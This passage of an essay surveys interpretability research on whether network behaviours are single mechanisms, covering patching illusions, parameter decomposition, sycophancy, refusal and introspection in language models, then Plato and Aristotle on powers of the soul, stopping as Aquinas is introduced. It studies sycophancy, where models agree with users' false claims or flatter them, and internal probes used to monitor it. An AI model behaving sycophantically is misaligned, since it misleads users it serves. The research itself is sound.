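The more ways a researcher may divide a network, the greater the risk that the search will produce a division that the network does not use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network of three hidden neurons. For an input *x*, the neurons have the activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

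*y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

Neuron 3 carries the input to the output. Neuron 1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output. Neuron 2 is connected to the output but is always inactive. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0), which leaves neuron 3 unchanged. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the run on 5. The patch achieves this without changing the neuron that normally determines the output, because it adds part of the difference in neuron 1 between the two runs to neuron 2.

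Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI). They looked in the eighth layer's MLP block for a direction that records which of the two names came first. Patching the whole block strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8 per cent, but patching one direction within the block weakened it by 46.7 per cent. At least three quarters of the dimensions of these activations have no effect on the block's output, which leaves plenty of room for directions like the one that neuron 1 provides. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test, falling from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent.

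Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that this is an illusion. They point out that the patch along the MLP direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure how far the patch shifts the model towards the other name, because several components usually contribute to one signal and three shifts of this size would together change the answer.

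The reply also applies the check to the three-neuron network. Removing the part of neuron 3's direction that cannot affect the output leaves a patch that moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the check would reject the neuron that Makelov and colleagues call faithful. This calculation leaves the remaining vector shortened. If we restore it to length 1, as patching a whole direction requires, the output reaches 5, but it also reaches 5 for the supposedly illusory direction. The check can't pick out neuron 3 on either calculation.

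Wu and colleagues conclude more generally that linear algebra has no preferred set of axes. Makelov and colleagues concede this for their small network, where rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction the faithful one, but reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream. That is a good reason to treat the two cases differently. Patching the whole MLP block shows what its normal variation contributes to the answer, which differs from what the single direction suggests. The effect of that direction is real, but it shows what the block can do in a state it does not normally enter, so it is poor evidence that the block helps produce the behaviour.

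### When the map is too powerful

The danger is greater if researchers may use non-linear maps as well as rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study alignment maps, which are reversible functions that re-express a layer's activations as the variables of a proposed algorithm. They prove that, if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output. A sufficiently complicated map can then perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, by identifying the input from the activations, calculating whatever intermediate value the algorithm calls for, and setting new activations that lead to the required output.

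In practice, even networks that cannot do the task can pass interchange tests. Sutter and colleagues used these tests to check whether language models represent the order of the names in IOI prompts. With a nonlinear map, the tests succeeded 100 per cent of the time in models with random, untrained weights. With a linear map, the tests came close to that rate only in a fully trained model, and their success during training roughly followed the model's performance.

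Restricting the search to linear maps avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is evidence that some information is not encoded that way. Linear maps may therefore miss a real part, but allowing every map makes it possible to find any part, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide which maps to allow. Researchers faced the same problem earlier with probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and did not settle it.

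Controls can still show whether a particular search is too flexible. Saha and colleagues used several in the motion and colour experiment. The learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps that stretched the space by exactly the same amounts averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010, so flexibility alone did not produce the separation.

They also tried pairs of tasks that should not separate. When both tasks were to choose the stronger stimulus, one with a delay and one without, the best index across all their linear settings was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0 in tanh networks. In the image model, the same training that separated a digit's content from its style did not separate its content from its category, which the content determines. Sutter and colleagues' results suggest a further control, which is to run the same search on an untrained network.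 If the search finds the same modules there, training did not produce them.

These controls answer the objection that the search could have found a separation anywhere. They don't show that the division it found is the only possible one or the best one.

### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition takes a different approach. It divides the network's weights and tries to state in advance what would make a set of weights one mechanism. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed three criteria:

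- Faithfulness: the parts must add up to the network's original weights.
- Minimality: the network should need as few parts as possible on any given input.
- Simplicity: each part should contain as little machinery as possible.

Faithfulness here concerns the weights themselves, whereas a circuit's faithfulness concerns its performance. A part may be spread over several layers. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in many neurons, all the weights responsible could form one part. Removing that part should not change the network's behaviour on inputs that don't involve the fact.

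In the two-neuron example, two weights lead into A (1 and 1) and two lead into B (1 and −1). We can divide the four weights by the behaviour they lead into or by the neuron they come from. Both divisions are faithful and have equally simple parts, but which one is more minimal depends on the inputs.

| Activations | A and B | Parts needed, divided by behaviour | Parts needed, divided by neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
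| (2, 2) | 4 and 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 0 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (3, 0) | 3 and 3 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 and −2 | 2 | 1 |

Dividing by behaviour is better if the network only receives inputs like those in the top two rows, and dividing by neuron is better if it only receives inputs like those in the bottom two. The weights are the same in both cases, so by these criteria the right division depends on the data as well as the network.

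Braun and colleagues applied the method to small artificial networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and recovered those mechanisms with small errors. But each part took up as much memory as the whole network, and the researchers had to guess how many parts an input would need. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses smaller parts. Each one belongs to a single weight matrix, reads one direction in the activations and writes to another. A second network predicts each part's importance on each input, from 0 to 1. If a part has importance 0.3, scaling it by a random factor between 0.3 and 1 should leave the output the same. This method was also tested only on toy networks.

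In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a language model. Their version, VPD, has a stricter robustness requirement. The unimportant parts must be removable in any combination, including the one an optimiser selects to do the most damage.

Without this demand, a decomposition could be a lookup table, with one part for each training example that gives the right output on that example. Keeping only that part and treating all the others as unimportant would always reproduce the output, but the parts would reveal nothing about how the network works. Such a decomposition fails the stricter test, because leaving some of the supposedly unimportant parts switched on would spoil the output. Under this test, VPD also counts two parts that cancel each other out as important, because removing only one of them changes the output, even though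 removing both does not.

### What VPD found in a language model

The model had four layers and 67 million weights. VPD divided 24 of its weight matrices into about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. With every part switched on, the model predicted text almost as well as the original. With only the parts that mattered at each position, it did about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training, so those parts leave out much of what the model learned.

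Many parts had recognisable roles, which often spanned several attention heads. One head in the second layer attended mostly to the previous token, so a researcher working with heads would probably call it the previous-token head. VPD instead found a pair of parts spread over several heads. One part is in the query weights, which are applied to the attending position, and the other is in the key weights, which are applied to the earlier positions it can attend to. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing other parts of the same matrix had no noticeable effect.

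The same "looking" part also works with another "offering" part, which is active on punctuation and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text. Under this division, attending to the previous token and attending to the last boundary share one part, and each also has one part of its own. Dividing the layer by heads would give a different count, since most heads take part in both behaviours.

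The number of active parts VPD finds does not seem to depend much on how many the researchers allow. When they varied the limit from half to four times the usual number, between 6,500 and 7,000 parts were active each time, by a slightly different measure of activity. But transcoders, which re-express the computation of MLP blocks as features, used more features whenever they were allowed more.

The number of parts was more stable than the parts themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from a different random start and matched each part to the most similar one in the other run. The average similarity was 0.28 on a scale where 1 means identical, well above the 0.01 for untrained parts but far from agreement. A stable count is therefore weak evidence that the method has found the network's own parts.

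The decomposition also only partly meets its own robustness criterion. The model's output was still partly sensible when the optimiser had 20 steps to find a damaging combination of unimportant parts, but it was almost unrelated to the original output after 160 steps.

The researchers are unsure that a fixed set of mechanisms exists. They describe parts that meet all the criteria as strong candidates for "ground truth" mechanisms, provided one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. They think there may be a space of equally good decompositions, because networks can usually reach a good solution in many ways.

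### Is there one right division?

Braun and colleagues write that a neuron-by-neuron description may be accurate and still fail to "carve the network at its joints". The phrase suggests that one division of the network is right whether or not anyone finds it. The toy networks support this view, since their designers knew the mechanisms and the method recovered them. The failures in Saha and colleagues' controls also support it. Some pairs of tasks separate and others don't under the same search, which would be hard to explain if divisions depended only on how we look.

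The disagreement between VPD's runs counts against this view, though not decisively. A realist can blame the search and predict that better methods will converge, but convergence is not always possible. If a two-neuron network receives inputs like (2, 2) and inputs like (3, 0) equally often, dividing it by behaviour and dividing it by neuron both require an average of 1.5 parts per input. A better search would not break that tie, so a realist would need another reason to prefer one division.

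Another answer is that the right division gives the shortest adequate description of the network. This is the principle of minimum description length, from which Braun and colleagues derived their criteria. It explains why even an accurate list of neurons is unsatisfactory, and it lets us compare divisions. Two divisions can tie, however, which is a problem for a realist. Someone must also decide what to describe and how accurately. VPD shortens the description of the weights that each input uses, but Bushnaq and colleagues say they want a short description of the computation and use the weights only as a stand-in. They also say that nobody has a general measure of how simple a computation is.

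The choice of what to describe can change the count directly. VPD's small parts can be grouped into larger ones, and the researchers' grouping method minimises

*cost* = sum over groups of *s* × (log₂ *k* + α*r*)

Here *s* is how often a group is important, *k* is the number of groups and *r* is the number of small parts in the group. The term log₂ *k* is the cost of naming a group to someone who already has the full list. The term α*r* is the cost of spelling the group out to someone who sees only one example. For two small parts that are important equally often, merging lowers the cost if

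α < *c* / (1 − *c*) × (log₂ *k*) / 2

where *c* is the chance that one is important when the other is. With 1,024 groups, two parts that occur together half the time should merge if α is below 5. Two that occur together 90 per cent of the time should merge if α is below 45. At α = 2 both pairs merge, at α = 10 only the second does, and at α = 50 neither does. The network is the same throughout. What changes is how much the researcher values a short account of a single example over a short account of the whole dataset.

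This leads to the third position, that the right division depends on the purpose. Bushnaq and colleagues come close to it when they ask how robust a decomposition has to be. Requiring too little robustness allows lookup tables, but requiring too much can exclude reasonable divisions, because the optimiser can exploit interference between parts that is too faint to matter in practice. They suggest considering which ablations people will realistically want to perform, and on which inputs. Saha and colleagues similarly associate different benefits with different levels of modularity. Separate neurons keep wiring short and limit the effects of local damage, which matters in a brain, while separate subspaces are enough for an engineer who can compute the right linear map.

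The number of modules depends on the purpose of the division, but some counts are still better than others. Once a researcher has fixed the permitted divisions, the inputs and the test, the network determines the result. Repeating the search with shuffled answers or on an untrained network can reveal whether the result came from the search itself. This view fits the evidence best. When several divisions serve the same purpose, it is sensible to choose the one that gives the shortest description, but nothing yet shows that a single division would give the shortest description for every purpose.

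In the two-neuron layer, an engineer who can only delete neurons cannot remove A without disturbing B, and should plan as if the two behaviours shared one mechanism. Subtracting the direction (1, 1) while the network runs, if the engineer has the means to do so, removes A and leaves B unchanged.

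## Are sycophancy, refusal and introspection each one mechanism?

Researchers steer full-sized language models by adding or subtracting directions in their activations. They often do this to behaviours that matter for AI safety, but the labels for these behaviours are broad. Sycophancy includes both agreeing with a user's mistakes and flattering the user. Refusal includes declining a request because it is dangerous and declining because the model lacks the information to answer. Introspection includes any accurate report a model gives of its own internal states. People chose these labels by looking at outputs, so each could refer to one mechanism or several.

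### Two kinds of agreement, and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues compared sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. In the 18 − 12 example, repeating the user's false claim is sycophantic agreement, and repeating a true one is genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, such as "You are brilliant", whether the user's claim is true or false.

For each behaviour, the researchers recorded the residual stream on replies that show it and on replies that don't. They then computed a difference-in-means direction:

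*direction* = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

The cosine between two of these directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, and by layer 25 their cosine was about 0.07. The cosine between the praise direction and either agreement direction was below 0.2 at every layer.

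To test whether these differences affect what the model writes, the researchers steered it by adding a multiple of one direction at one layer:

*new activation* = *old activation* + α × *direction*

A positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative α should weaken it. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.99, adding one unit of either also adds 0.99 units of the other, so steering can hardly separate them. If their cosine is 0.07, adding one unit of either adds only 0.07 units of the other.

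The table shows how much the steered behaviour changed, in percentage points averaged over layers. The figure in brackets is the largest change in either of the other two behaviours.

| Behaviour steered | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 (1.0) | 10.4 (1.5) | 7.1 (0.6) |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 (0.4) | 4.1 (0.2) | 7.6 (2.2) |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 (0.4) | 3.9 (0.0) | 38.8 (7.9) |

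These results are better evidence that praise is separate from agreement than that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate from each other. Half of the users' claims were true and the unsteered model answered almost every question correctly, so genuine agreement was already at its maximum of about 50 per cent and sycophantic agreement was close to zero. If a single direction made the model agree with any claim, true or false, adding it could raise only sycophantic agreement, and subtracting it could lower only genuine agreement. The researchers added the sycophantic direction and subtracted the genuine one, so a single direction for agreement would have produced much the same figures.

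A harder test, with questions about popular misconceptions, partly avoids this problem. The unsteered model agreed with false claims in 49.8 per cent of its answers, so steering could raise or lower this rate. Steering sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed any other, and the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9. The two kinds of agreement seem separable, but less cleanly than the table suggests.

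Whether sycophantic and genuine agreement appear to share a mechanism also depends on which layer is examined. In roughly the first ten layers, removing the directions for genuine agreement made sycophantic agreement harder to detect too. In those layers, both seem to depend on a general signal that the reply matches the user's claim. In later layers the removal made little difference, and steering only began to have an effect around layer 20. After layer 30 the two directions became somewhat more similar again, perhaps because both kinds of agreement end by producing the user's answer.

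Steering also doesn't show how the model produces the two signals. A steering vector enters the residual stream at a particular layer, so its effects depend only on how later components respond to it. If steering is selective, later components must respond differently to the two directions, but the same earlier components may have written both.

### Shared heads, separate directions

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked at those earlier components. In twelve models, Pandey measured how much each attention head's output differed between true and false statements, and between users with right and wrong opinions. The heads with the largest differences were mostly the same in both cases, with a median overlap of 67 per cent. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same, but only 5 of 15 were when the comparison task didn't require a judgement of correctness.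 The connections between heads also had very similar effects whether the model was judging facts, deferring to a user or lying on instruction.

Setting the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent, but accuracy on true-or-false statements only moved from 69 to 70 per cent. Pandey concludes that the heads carry a signal that the user is wrong, and that the model normally needs this signal to resist pressure. The steady accuracy also shows that the model can judge statements without these heads, even though they produce the signal in both tasks. Measuring overlap by the size of a head's output therefore overstates how much the two tasks depend on the same heads.

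The same heads can also write different signals. When users gave opinions on contested questions with no right answer, the model's agreement with them involved many of the same heads, but the heads' output was nearly orthogonal to the signal for factual error. Comparing directions would suggest two mechanisms, even though comparing heads would suggest one. Pandey points out that earlier studies had taken limited overlap between directions as evidence of distinct mechanisms.

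Jain, Yost and Abdullah found a similar mismatch in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) when they divided sycophancy more finely. They gave Gemma-2-9B personas that agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and tested each in 948 social situations. An AI judge sorted the replies into five categories, the three types of sycophancy plus neutral and deliberately non-sycophantic replies. It was right 57.8 per cent of the time and correctly identified only 18.7 per cent of the conflict-avoiding replies. Yet simple classifiers using the model's activations separated the three types perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

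That separation could have come from the persona instructions, which differ between modes. A classifier still reached 96.7 per cent without them, when only the situation suggested a mode. However, Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the situations may explain this result.

Of the 96 attention heads tested, 26 mattered more for warm agreement than for the other modes, and none mattered specifically for approval-seeking or conflict-avoiding agreement. Approval-seeking agreement was still the easiest to reproduce by steering. Adding eight directions to a neutral run recovered 98 per cent of the change in behaviour. The modes differed most clearly around layer 18, but removing their directions had the greatest effect on the output several layers later. Jain and colleagues conclude that separate representations need not mean separate circuits.

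### Judging harm and refusing

A model might refuse a request because it classifies the request as harmful, or because the wording resembles that of requests it usually refuses. "How to kill the lights in my room" is harmless but contains an alarming verb. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such cases to test whether three chat models represent harm and refusal separately.

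The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the request and again just before the reply. When the model refused a harmless request, its activations were closer to those for other harmless requests at the first position, but closer to those for other refused requests at the second. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

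Adding either direction made the models refuse more harmless requests, so this test could not distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. The right answer for a harmless request is "No", which is also a word of refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

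This is stronger evidence than the low cosine because it shows that the two directions do different things, even though both can lead to refusal. It doesn't show that they belong to independent mechanisms. They are more likely to be steps in a sequence, where a judgement of harm normally contributes to a decision to refuse, much as recognising a digit contributes to choosing a button. Each step can be modified separately, but most refusals of harmful requests would involve both.

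Refusal also has more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven sets of refusals, including those based on safety, missing abilities and unclear requests, and finds a different direction for each. But steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing more of the requests the model should refuse and refusing too many others. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that several distinct directions control safety refusals about equally well. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds that directions for missing knowledge and for safety both tend to increase refusals, but change the reason the model gives.

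A simple arrangement would explain these results. Suppose one late component adds the activations along two directions at right angles (cosine 0), and the model refuses if the total is above 1. An activation of 1.2 along either direction alone would then cause a refusal. Another component could respond to only one direction and determine which reason the model gives. The model would have two signals and two kinds of explanation but only one decision to refuse. This may not be true of every refusal, since *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* finds that even five directions together do not reliably control refusals in general contexts.

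### Noticing, naming and locating a change

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested introspection by adding the direction for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations and asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

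Lindsey suggests that the most mundane explanation for this and related abilities is a set of circuits that each support one narrow kind of introspection. Part of the evidence is that the best depth for injecting a concept differed between tasks. Injecting it about two thirds of the way through the model worked best for two tasks, noticing the concept and reporting it while copying out a sentence. In another test, Lindsey put an unrelated word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident, but injecting the matching concept beforehand made it more likely to accept the word as its own. This worked best just past halfway through the model, and injecting the concept at the layer that was best for the other two tasks had no such effect.

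Lindsey takes the shared layer as a sign of shared mechanisms and the different layer as a sign of a separate one. Neither inference is strong. A layer has many components, so two circuits can easily respond to injections at the same depth. One circuit could also respond best at different depths if two tasks supply it with information at different stages.

Interventions provide better evidence. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma3-27B detects an injected concept. By default, a group of "gate" features pushes the model to answer no. An injected concept activates earlier features that suppress these gates, which allows the model to answer yes. Resetting the leading gates to their values without an injection reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. To test naming separately, the researchers started the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought.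 Resetting the gates then lowered correct naming only from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent, so naming depends on the gates much less than detection does.

Models can also detect an injection without correctly naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two very large models. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" about three quarters of the time. The signal it detected evidently carried little information about which concept had been injected. Putting the injected word into the conversation beforehand raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. Naming improved more at every layer, but because detection also improved, the two are not cleanly dissociated.

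Some of these detections may not be introspective. Under one of the stronger injection settings, Qwen also said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald therefore compare the rate of detection with the rate of such false claims. At some layers, the detection rate is still clearly higher.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a model must say which of ten marked tokens received an injection, or that none did. The researchers found 32 "gate" heads that affect whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router" heads that affect which position it reports. They then combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. In three models, the answer matched the router heads' position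 in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5 per cent. Both groups affect how often the model reports a change, so Zou and colleagues describe detecting a change and locating it as the groups' main roles rather than as completely separate functions.

There is also evidence that one mechanism can serve many versions of an introspective task. In Gemma3-27B, different injected concepts activate different early features, but these converge on a common set of gates. Zou and colleagues chose their heads using the labels 0 to 9, and the same heads worked when the labels were letters or words, in order or shuffled.

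It is less clear that one mechanism serves different tasks. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that ablating whole attention layers hardly affected detection, but the gate heads in Zou and colleagues' task are attention heads. The location of the injection probably explains the difference. When the injection is also present where the model answers, MLP blocks can respond to it directly. When it is only at an earlier token, attention has to carry the information forward. Even "noticing an injection" may therefore involve two partly different mechanisms.

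*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a similar difference in how models recognise their own text. A model's unprompted reactions to text it did not write depend on an internal measure of how surprising the text is. When researchers ask it directly whether someone else wrote part of a reply, it seems to use another mechanism, which starts only when it is about to answer.

Behavioural tests also suggest that introspection is not a single capacity, though less conclusively. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B was better than Grok 4.1 Fast at predicting a particular word of its own reply (60.4 to 57.0 per cent), but worse at working out which of several similar questions had produced a reply (42.2 to 60.7 per cent). This could reflect different introspective capacities or different skills in handling words and questions.

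### What carries over in practice

If two behaviours share only some steps, how training on one affects the other will depend on which step the training changes. Pandey trained two models against sycophancy and reduced it by 93 per cent in one and 46 per cent in the other, but the internal signal for a false claim stayed almost the same by the study's measure. The training apparently changed how the models used the signal rather than whether they produced it. A model that has become less sycophantic may therefore be no less likely to lie on instruction, even though the two behaviours use many of the same heads. There is even less reason to expect it to stop flattering users, since praise is largely separate from agreement at every layer Vennemeyer and colleagues examined. Developers who want to reduce several of these behaviours need to measure each one after training.

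The signal's persistence is useful for monitoring. A probe trained on one behaviour can detect a related one if both behaviours use the same direction. In Gemma-2-2B, probes transferred between factual errors and sycophancy with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such a probe would probably miss agreement on matters of opinion, because the same heads write in a different direction in those cases. Ablating the heads could still affect both kinds of agreement, because both rely on them.

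A monitor must also measure the right step. The signal that a user's claim is false should be present whether the model corrects the user or agrees, so a monitor can detect sycophancy only by combining that signal with the model's answer. For refusal, Zhao and colleagues built a monitor that measures the harmfulness signal instead of the decision to refuse. It correctly classified 78.5 to 100 per cent of the harmless requests that their three models had refused. A separate model trained to classify requests was correct on 50 to 84.4 per cent.

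Training a model to introspect may generalise even less. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report internal values such as a neuron's activation. With ordinary training, the reports were accurate on normal text but often failed to change when the researchers altered the neuron, because the models had learned to estimate the activation from other information that usually varied with it. Adding altered activations to the training examples corrected most of this. The ability then extended to other positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers that weren't included in training. The models also used overlapping but distinct attention heads to report natural and altered activations. A model that reliably detects injected concepts may therefore still report its states unreliably in ordinary use.

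## How did Plato, Aristotle and the medieval philosophers divide powers by their acts?

Greek and medieval philosophers inferred different powers of the soul from different acts long before the study of brains or neural networks. By "soul" most of them meant whatever makes a living thing alive, so even plants have one. Living things grow, see, want and think, and these philosophers asked whether each of these acts needs its own power. Many also asked whether a soul with several powers must have several parts.

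### Plato's two tests

In Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates wants to distinguish knowledge from belief. He treats both as powers, which, like sight and hearing, enable us to do whatever we can do. A power has no colour or shape to identify it by, so he looks only at what it is set over and what it does. He calls two powers the same if they are set over the same thing and have the same effect, and different if they are set over different things and have different effects.

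Some powers seem to differ on only one count. Washing and dyeing, for example, are both set over cloth, but one cleans it and the other colours it. Harte (2017), in *Knowing and Believing in Republic 5*, describes two ways to read the test. On the first, powers that match on both counts are the same and powers that differ on both are different, so the test doesn't settle whether washing and dyeing are one power or two. On the second, different powers always differ on both counts, and no pair can match on one and differ on the other.

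The choice matters because Socrates then argues that knowledge and belief, being different powers, must be set over different things. On the first reading this is a fallacy, since the two powers might share an object and differ only in their effects. On the second the argument is valid, but it seems to follow that nobody can know what someone else merely believes. That would be a problem for Plato, who wants philosophers to rule because of what they know. Their knowledge would be of little use if it covered justice in general but not whether a particular action was just.

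Harte accepts the second reading and avoids this result by explaining "set over" differently. The Greek verb is a military term for assigning troops to a post, and a soldier with a post can still act elsewhere. Sight has colour as its special object, but we also see people and places by way of their colours. A carving knife can prune a vine, although pruning is the special task of a pruning knife. Knowledge could likewise extend to particular actions without having them as its special object.

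On this reading, the object and the effect are not independent measurements. Washing would be set over cloth as something that can be dirty, and dyeing over cloth as something that can take a colour. This removes the mixed case, but only by describing each object in terms of the job. Someone who didn't yet know whether washing and dyeing were one power or two could not find out by looking at the cloth.

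Plato's other test relies on conflict. Socrates says that the same thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing. Some people are thirsty yet refuse to drink. Thirst pulls them towards the drink while something holds them back. These are opposites, so whatever holds them back must be different from what thirsts. Socrates identifies it as the part of the soul that reasons. He insists that thirst as such is a desire for drink, not for good drink. Otherwise thirst itself might lead someone to refuse bad water, and the refusal would not show that a second part of the soul was involved.

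It is less clear how separate the two sources are. Socrates discusses an archer who seems to push and pull the bow at once, and replies that one hand pushes while the other pulls. His other example is a spinning top, which stands still with respect to its axis and moves with respect to its circumference. The archer's hands are separate parts, since he could lose one and keep the other, but a top's axis can't be removed from it. The conflict in the thirsty man shows that the soul is complex in some way, but the archer and the top are both models that could explain that conflict.

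Socrates argues for a third part of the soul with the story of Leontius, who saw corpses by the place of execution and wanted to look at them, but was disgusted with himself for wanting to. He gave in and shouted at his own eyes. Socrates concludes that anger differs from appetite, because Leontius's anger opposed his desire. Anger is harder to separate from reason, because Socrates thinks it normally supports reason. One argument is that small children and animals have plenty of anger but little or no reason. This shows one power existing without the other, which is evidence that they differ even if they never conflict. Socrates also cites a case of conflict, a line of Homer in which Odysseus rebukes his own heart. He takes the line to show the reflective part of the soul restraining the part that feels unreasoning anger.

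### Aristotle's order of definition

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle reasons that because powers depend on acts, we should define objects first, then acts, then powers. To say what the power of perception is, we first have to say what perceiving is, because we must ask what a thing does before we ask what enables it to do it. For the same reason, we have to describe the things that can be perceived before we describe perceiving. An account of the nutritive power therefore starts with food, moves on to feeding, and only then describes the capacity to feed.

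If an object is meant to explain a capacity, we must define the object without relying on that capacity. *Separability vs. Difference* (Klaus Corcilius and Pavel Gregorić, 2010) cites Aristotle's remark in the *Metaphysics* that if we define sight as the sight of whatever it is the sight of, we have said the same thing twice. We have to say that it is of colour, which we can describe without mentioning sight.

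Under this order, different kinds of act can belong to the same power. Aristotle assigns feeding and reproduction to one power, though they look very different. Corcilius and Gregorić explain that both preserve the same form, feeding in the individual and reproduction in its offspring. But he concludes that perceiving and having opinions differ enough to belong to different capacities.

### When is a capacity a part?

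Aristotle lists the powers of nutrition, perception, thought and movement, then asks whether each is a soul or a part of a soul. If it is a part, he asks whether it is separable only in account, meaning in its definition, or also in place. Plato's *Timaeus* had put reason in the head, spirit in the chest and appetite in the belly.

Aristotle uses an observation about insects to argue that the soul's powers don't have separate places in the body. When someone cuts certain insects in two, each segment can still perceive and move for a while. He argues that a segment that perceives must also feel pleasure and pain, and therefore have desires. If perception and movement had separate places, a cut between them should leave one segment that perceives and another that moves. Instead, each segment has a smaller soul with all the powers of the original. Aristotle thinks the segments soon die because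 they lack the organs they need to maintain themselves. He leaves thought out of the argument because he suspects that it can exist without the other powers.

The divided insects are evidence against separate locations only for the powers the segments keep, and only in animals that survive the cut. They also leave open whether the powers are parts in some other sense. Later in the work, Aristotle returns to this question and complains that philosophers who divide the soul by its powers end up with far too many parts, in a sense infinitely many. If reason, spirit and appetite are parts, he argues, there is more reason to count nutrition, perception and imagination as parts, since they differ from one another more than spirit and appetite do.

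Aristotle also resists Plato's inference that conflicting desires belong to separate parts of the soul. He accepts that appetites can oppose one another, as when we think we should hold back for the sake of the future but desire what is in front of us. But he concludes that a single kind of thing moves the animal, the faculty of appetite, which different objects can pull in different directions. Plato's division would split this faculty among all the parts of the soul, with wishes in the reasoning part and desire and passion outside it.

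Many modern scholars have held that for Aristotle a part of the soul is simply a capacity. Corcilius and Gregorić reply that Aristotle's complaint would then count against his own view. They distinguish being different in account from being separable in account. A doctor and a patient are different in account, since to be one is not to be the other, but they are not separable, because we cannot define either without mentioning the other. A doctor and a musician are different and also separable, because we can define each without mentioning the other. Separability can also run in only one direction. We can define a doctor without mentioning medical associations, but we cannot define a member of a medical association without mentioning doctors.

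Corcilius and Gregorić propose that, for Aristotle, a capacity is a part of the soul only if its definition mentions no other capacity. Only three of the soul's many capacities pass this test: nutrition, perception and thought. Imagination fails because Aristotle defines it as a change that results from perception, and memory fails because its definition mentions images. Desire fails because its object is what someone perceives or thinks to be good. The power of movement fails because every attempt to define it brings in desire, imagination or perception. Corcilius and Gregorić compare this distinction between capacities and parts with Fodor's remark that people can agree about everything a mind is able to do and still disagree about its faculties, because a list of faculties is a theory about what causes those abilities.

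Corcilius and Gregorić acknowledge that Aristotle never states this criterion, and it fits the senses somewhat poorly. We can define sight by colour and hearing by sound without mentioning any other capacity, so by this criterion each should be a part. They answer that the senses are aspects of a single power of perception, since we could not tell white from sweet unless one thing perceived both. That is a good reason to unite the senses, but it does not come from the criterion. On their account, independence of definition seems necessary for being a part but not quite sufficient.

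### Aquinas's argument

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas gave the most explicit defence of dividing powers by their acts. He argues as follows in the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether the powers are distinguished by their acts and objects*.

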